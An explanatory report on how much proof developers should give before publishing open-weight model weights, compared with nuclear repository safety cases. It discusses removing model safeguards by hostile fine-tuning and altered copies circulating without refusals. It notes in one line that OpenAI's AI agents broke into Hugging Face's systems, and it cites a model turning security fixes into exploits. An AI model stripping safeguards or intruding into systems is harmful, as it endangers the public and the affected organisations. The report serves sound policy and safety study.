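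The gap between the developers' claims and the outsiders' results is a reason to discount any durability test that a developer has run only on its own defence. The developer chooses which attacks to try, and a safeguard that survives one kind can fail against another. The step count is also less impressive than it sounds, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. Obtaining suitable training material might be a bigger obstacle, but they say nobody knows how big.

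A safeguard must also hold against everyone who tries to break it. If 300 groups tried independently, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. Real attempts are not independent because attackers learn from each other, but this mostly helps the attackers. Once someone shares an altered copy of the model, the safeguard protects only against people who do not look for that copy.

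### Trials with novices

Tests of a model on its own can't show how much it would help an untrained person. Researchers can study this more directly by recruiting novices and randomly giving half of them the model and the other half only ordinary internet access. Both groups attempt the same harmless laboratory task, and the difference between their success rates is called uplift.

Small trials leave a lot of doubt. Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and 5 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of:

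√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.071

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the trial is consistent with both no help and a more than threefold increase in success. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%.

The result also depends on who counts as a novice. Zhang argues that before the trial, researchers should describe the person they are worried about, including that person's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A student who gives up after two weeks poorly represents a determined group with a year to work. For an open-weight model, participants should also use a version that no longer refuses, or the trial will measure a safeguard that others can remove.

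The gpt-oss study reports no trial of this kind, although OpenAI defines its High level for biology by the help a model gives to novices. The study relied on tests of the model working alone. A large trial takes months to organise, and more capable open models may well be available by the time it is finished.

### What comes to light after release

After publishing a model's weights, the developer learns about the model mostly from what other people choose to make public. Download counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show how many people use the model. One company may download it once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download it every day.

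Altered copies provide more evidence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Researchers can download and test these copies. They can often identify the original model by comparing weights, though this is difficult if someone has combined several models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights or in the text a model produces, but ordinary modifications can erase it.

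Outsiders also keep discovering what the original model can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's list included a report that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its delivery to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI cannot take the model back, though Firefox's developers can respond by shortening the delay.

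Incidents can also show how people use open models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Investigators can establish this partly because they can find the images in circulation. Someone who privately asks a language model for help with a pathogen leaves no such evidence. Incidents can count in a model's favour, too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026.

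Some uses will never be visible, including private copies, models running offline and attempts that fail. A lack of reported disasters is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose five serious misuses of a model had taken place, and investigators had a 10% chance of tracing each one back to it. The chance that they would have traced none is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

So they would more likely than not have found nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as proof that open models are safe.

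### What developers publish

Most developers of open-weight models have published little of this evidence. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations whose models people had downloaded most from Hugging Face, among those that had released one in 2025, and read the technical documents for each organisation's most popular model family. They recorded whether the documents mentioned five kinds of safety measure:

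| Measure | Model families that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing altered versions of the model | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies after release | 0 |

gpt-oss was the only family with reported tests of altered versions. Of the six that mentioned training data, two gave it no more than three sentences, and some of the others described later safety training rather than the filtering that seems to last longest. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have done work it did not report. They also did not judge the quality of the work, so the table measures disclosure rather than safety.

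Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable evaluations. They also found that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework, though Meta had not promised to publish one.

Practice may have improved since. The documents for Z.AI's 2025 model, GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five measures, but the company released GLM-5.3 in stages the following year. The framework that Z.AI staff helped write calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases, but the framework gives no results of such tests for GLM-5.3.

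No developer appears to have published a full safety case for an open-weight release. A search of arXiv, the site where AI researchers post most of their papers, found none, though a company could have written one and kept it private. The gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues comes closest, since they state a threat, test the model against it and list the study's weaknesses. But they cover only biology and cybersecurity, and they say the study was not meant to settle how risky the release was. OpenAI made that decision itself, using other information not given in the study.

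## Whether these proof standards fit published model weights

According to NEA (2020), a repository's safety case has to hold "beyond the time when active control of the facility can be relied on". Developers can't rely on active control of published weights from the day of release, so the repository standard might also work for models.

### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most advanced models write a structured argument for safety before each major decision. A reviewer checks the argument and passes it to whoever makes the decision, and the model counts as unsafe unless the argument is convincing. They sketched an example in which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people, but they did not propose that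 figure as a limit.

The model in the sketch runs on the developer's own servers. The sketch allows a margin for a year of better tools and some further training, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once progress uses up that margin. A developer who had published the weights could also write a new case, but could not withdraw the model if that case failed, so the original case would have to cover every later improvement in tools.

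Later work has questioned how much confidence such a case can give. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven independent parts requires 99.3% confidence in each part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases tend to base the claim that a model is safe on final tests that found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the methods used in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. Published weights meet these conditions even less well than a closed model, because anyone can redesign the system.

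Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on AI that draw on nuclear history. The lessons she describes come from the invention of the atomic bomb, arms control, the IAEA and the regulation of nuclear power, not from waste disposal. One of those works, on controlling computer chips as governments control uranium, noted that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. That may be true of bomb material, but sealing a repository is a fairly close parallel to an irreversible release. Feakins and colleagues cite a Nuclear Energy Agency report on uncertainty in safety cases in passing. No published work appears to apply the repository standard to the release of weights, so the comparison that follows is new and no specialist has tested it.

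### A release file for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model called M and gives an independent reviewer this file. All the figures are invented for this example.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Biology tests after hostile fine-tuning | 2 points above the best open-weight model, 4 points below a closed model that its developer judged not to be dangerous |
| Trial with 200 novices in each group | 10% succeed with the internet alone, 13% with a version of M that no longer refuses |
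| Filtering of dangerous biology from the training data | Outside testers needed 4,000 steps of fine-tuning to restore the missing knowledge |
| Six months of use on the company's servers | No serious incident found |
| Cybersecurity tests | Run only on the version with its safeguards in place |

The easiest part of the repository standard to apply is that it does not require absolute proof. Nobody can prove that no one will ever misuse M, so a reviewer who demanded such proof would block every release. But the NRC's rule accepts less than absolute proof for disposal because such proof is "impossible to attain", and that reason applies only to doubts that nobody can remove. The company could test an altered version of M for cybersecurity within weeks, so the reviewer should send that part of the file back. The company could also keep M on its servers for longer and learn more from how people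 use it.

The reviewer also must not ignore an important factor because it is hard to measure. For M, such factors include how many people would want to misuse it and how much better the available tools will be in two years. EPA's drilling test handles one such factor by not requiring an estimate of how likely drilling is. Similarly, the company assumed that someone would train M to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measured the result. From this the reviewer learns roughly how much help a skilled attacker would get, but not how many attackers there will be.

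The same rule applies to benefits. The reviewer has to take into account research that would use M's weights, even if the company cannot say how many researchers would do it or what they would discover.

### Attackers look for the worst case

Considering the full range of values, and not only the extremes, makes sense for corrosion, because water does not seek out the weakest container. People who misuse a model do look for its weakest point. Suppose there are 100 ways to alter M, and xᵢ is the score M reaches on a test of dangerous ability after alteration i. If alterations happened at random, each with probability pᵢ, the expected score would be:

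average = Σ (pᵢ × xᵢ)

If 99 of 100 equally likely alterations give a score of 5 and the other gives 60, the average is 5.55. An attacker who can try them all gets 60, nearly eleven times as much, so a reviewer who judged M by the average would badly understate the risk.

EPA's objections to worst-case analysis still partly apply here. The highest score the company found is only the highest among the alterations it tried. A reviewer who assumes the best alteration, unlimited money, a team of experts and no police interest is describing a very unlikely attacker. A reasonable compromise is to assume the worst for whatever attackers can choose, such as how they alter the model and which tools they connect to it. The analysis would then use the full range of possibilities for what they cannot choose, such as whether a culture grows or a supplier reports a suspicious order.

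The full range also suits accidents. Tse and colleagues include among these the flaws that spread from a popular open model into the many products built on it. Nobody is searching for the worst outcome here, so analysts can treat these flaws much as they treat a bad weld.

### No geological record of misuse

To compare M with a yearly limit like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer needs to know how often disasters would happen. In simple form, the expected number of extra disasters a year is:

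λ = N × Δp

Here N is the number of groups that attempt a mass-casualty attack each year, and Δp is how much M raises each group's chance of success. When λ is very small, it approximately equals the yearly probability of a disaster.

The trial with novices does not give a value for Δp. It found a difference of 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +9, on one harmless laboratory task. A real attack involves many more steps, and M may not help at all with some of them.

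We can't get λ from history either. If no disaster has happened in t years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/t. Three years without a disaster caused by an open-weight model would show only that such disasters happen less than about once a year. That limit is 10 million times the rate in the sketch, and lowering it to that rate by observation alone would take 30 million years without a disaster. Experts on Yucca Mountain also disagreed widely about the chance of a volcanic eruption, but they had millions of years of rock to study. The rate of misuse can also change within months, as people learn what a model can do.

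Even if the reviewer asked experts for ranges and calculated a distribution, the result would depend mostly on a guess about the top of one range, so the reviewer could not responsibly find that M is above or below the limit. Suppose the experts put N between 0.1 and 10, and Δp between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000. Then λ could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. If every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, the mean is about 2 in 10,000, nearly 2,000 times the figure in the sketch. Lowering the top of the range for Δp from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would cut the mean about sixtyfold, and no experiment could show which of the two is right.

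### Test scores as indicators

Repository regulators could not know some facts about future people, so they treated dose as an indicator, and the reviewer could treat M's test scores the same way. This needs what Navarro calls a postulate, such as that a model with a higher score gives an attacker more help. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much more help each extra point on a biology test represents, whereas radiation specialists can convert a millisievert into an estimated cancer risk.

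Scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating harm. The reviewer can find that M is slightly ahead of the best open-weight model in biology, provided the company put as much effort into training that model before testing it.

The file also contains fewer separate lines of argument than it seems to. The biology tests and the trial both used versions that the company had altered, so poor fine-tuning by the company would make both results look reassuring. The evidence on filtering depends less on the company's skill, because outsiders carried out the attack. The six months of use are weak evidence, because those users risked losing their accounts.

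A real company also would not have to give the file to an independent reviewer. Under the arrangement Buhl and colleagues describe, the reviewer may work for the developer, and the developer's board may make the final decision. Yucca Mountain, by contrast, had an outside decision-maker and a hearing at which Nevada could challenge particular claims. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the decision-maker would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. A hearing like Nevada's might avoid this difficulty, since opponents would challenge the developer's argument instead of writing a complete one of their own.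 Some of the biology results would have to stay confidential because they could help an attacker, so only opponents with clearance could challenge them.

At the end of the review, the reviewer could conclude that M adds little in biology beyond what the best open-weight model already offers. But the reviewer could not set an upper limit on M's yearly risk, or draw any conclusion about cyberattacks until the company had tested an altered version.

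### Marginal risk and its rising baseline

The finding about biology is a judgement of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

There is a good argument for judging releases only on marginal risk. An attacker can already download a model nearly as capable as M, so withholding M would protect hardly anyone and would deprive everyone else of its benefits. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Nobody knows how many people want to carry out an attack, but if the number is about the same with or without M, a reviewer can judge the proportional increase in risk without knowing that number. However, Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

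The main weakness of the method is that every release can raise the level used to judge the next one. If each of n releases adds a proportion g to the risk, the total is:

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 5% (g = 5%), twenty releases raise it to 2.65 times its starting level. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Natural background does not have this problem, because the uranium in Finnish groundwater does not increase when another country seals a repository. The next repository developer therefore faces the same comparison. An open release also raises the baseline permanently, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model.

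A regulator could fix the baseline at a certain date and limit the total increase. If the limit were 50% and each release added 5%, eight releases would fit. The ninth developer would have to show that its model added almost nothing, even if the model was no more dangerous than the eight before it. That seems unfair, but the ICRP's dose limit for the public works the same way, because it covers nearly all man-made sources together. A greater difficulty is that a developer in another country could ignore the limit and use up the rest of the allowance.

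The regulator would also have to decide which existing models count. Tse and colleagues suggest using the closed frontier as a guide. A model that exceeds it would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and a model well below it would need only light checks. This is simple to apply, but an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and avoid losing the account. An attacker may therefore get more practical help from M, even though it trails the closed model by 4 points.

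Developers can also misuse the argument by counting models that nobody has published yet. If two companies each treat the other's expected release as part of the baseline, both may publish models that neither would have published alone.

### How much a developer should have to prove

The argument for requiring a safety case before every release of an advanced model resembles Shrader-Frechette's argument about repositories. The decision is irreversible, most of the people at risk did not agree to it, and the developer knows the most about the model. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. They point out that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

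But the review of M shows that a developer may be unable to prove what such a rule requires. If the safety case must establish a very low yearly risk, no capable open model is likely to pass. If the reviewer accepts whatever the developer can provide, the result may be what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which documents are used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. A safety case would be more useful if it had to establish something testable, such as a stated limit on how much help skilled attackers can get from the model after altering it.

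British safety law offers another standard: developers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues see this as a way to handle tiny chances of enormous harm. A reviewer could use it to ask whether the company had filtered its data and released M in stages, without having to estimate λ. But keeping the weights private is also practicable and reduces the risk more than anything else, so the reviewer would still have to decide whether losing the benefits of openness was grossly disproportionate to that reduction.

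Supporters of openness think its benefits justify a presumption in favour of release. Some research on how models work needs direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hospitals and other users with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises, and people can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the number a year earlier. They add that few studies have measured what open-weight models contribute to the economy. The strongest argument for the presumption is that a regulator will refuse release too often if it demands firm evidence of safety but gives no weight to benefits it cannot measure.

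The presumption is less convincing for a model that would be the most capable ever published, because publishing the weights is irreversible and the developer could still do it later. Suppose a six-month delay loses 6 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would cause 100 units of harm after release. Waiting then avoids 10 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit lost. It avoids much less if another company will release a similar model next month anyway. Giving researchers controlled access during the delay would preserve some of the benefits.

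With a capability threshold, developers or regulators would not have to weigh all this for each release. They would decide in advance how much dangerous ability is too much and withhold the weights of any model above that level. A great advantage is that they would not need to estimate λ. They would also settle the rule before a company had spent heavily on a model, because Justice Douglas feared that a regulator would find it hardest to refuse after such spending. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that it should apply to the ability a well-resourced attacker could bring out by fine-tuning.

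They found that nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They also make the threshold depend on society's defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so a model could be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable in two years. This is sensible, but it requires some of the judgement that a threshold was supposed to avoid. A threshold can also become pointless once another developer has published a model above it, because refusing a similar model would then protect few people, which is again the argument for marginal risk.

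### What current law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act currently treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on what that means in practice. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of a very large open model therefore cannot avoid the safety duties by publishing its weights.

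The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in final form in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

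Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the Code has no equivalent of EPA's dose limits or of "reasonable expectation" as a standard for how sure the developer must be. Its strictest wording is in a recital, where signatories accept that they will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. That wording applies only to the choice of method, not to the decision to release a model. Another recital recognises the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment, but it does not specify what a developer should then do.

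The Code contains something close to a marginal-risk test. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. If a model that qualified this way could serve as the reference for the next, the standard could drift just as a marginal-risk baseline does. And if the reference is a closed model, similar scores are weak evidence that an open model is still as safe once someone has removed its safeguards.

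California came close to setting a standard of proof. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, describes SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models assess their risks and submit to oversight. An early version asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the same phrase the NRC uses for reactors. Legislators changed this to "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct more than certainty about the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, a narrower California law in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they do not have to prove to a regulator that a release is safe.

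The EU can do more after a release than California can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026, and enforcement can include recalling a model. A recall of an open-weight model could remove only the official download.
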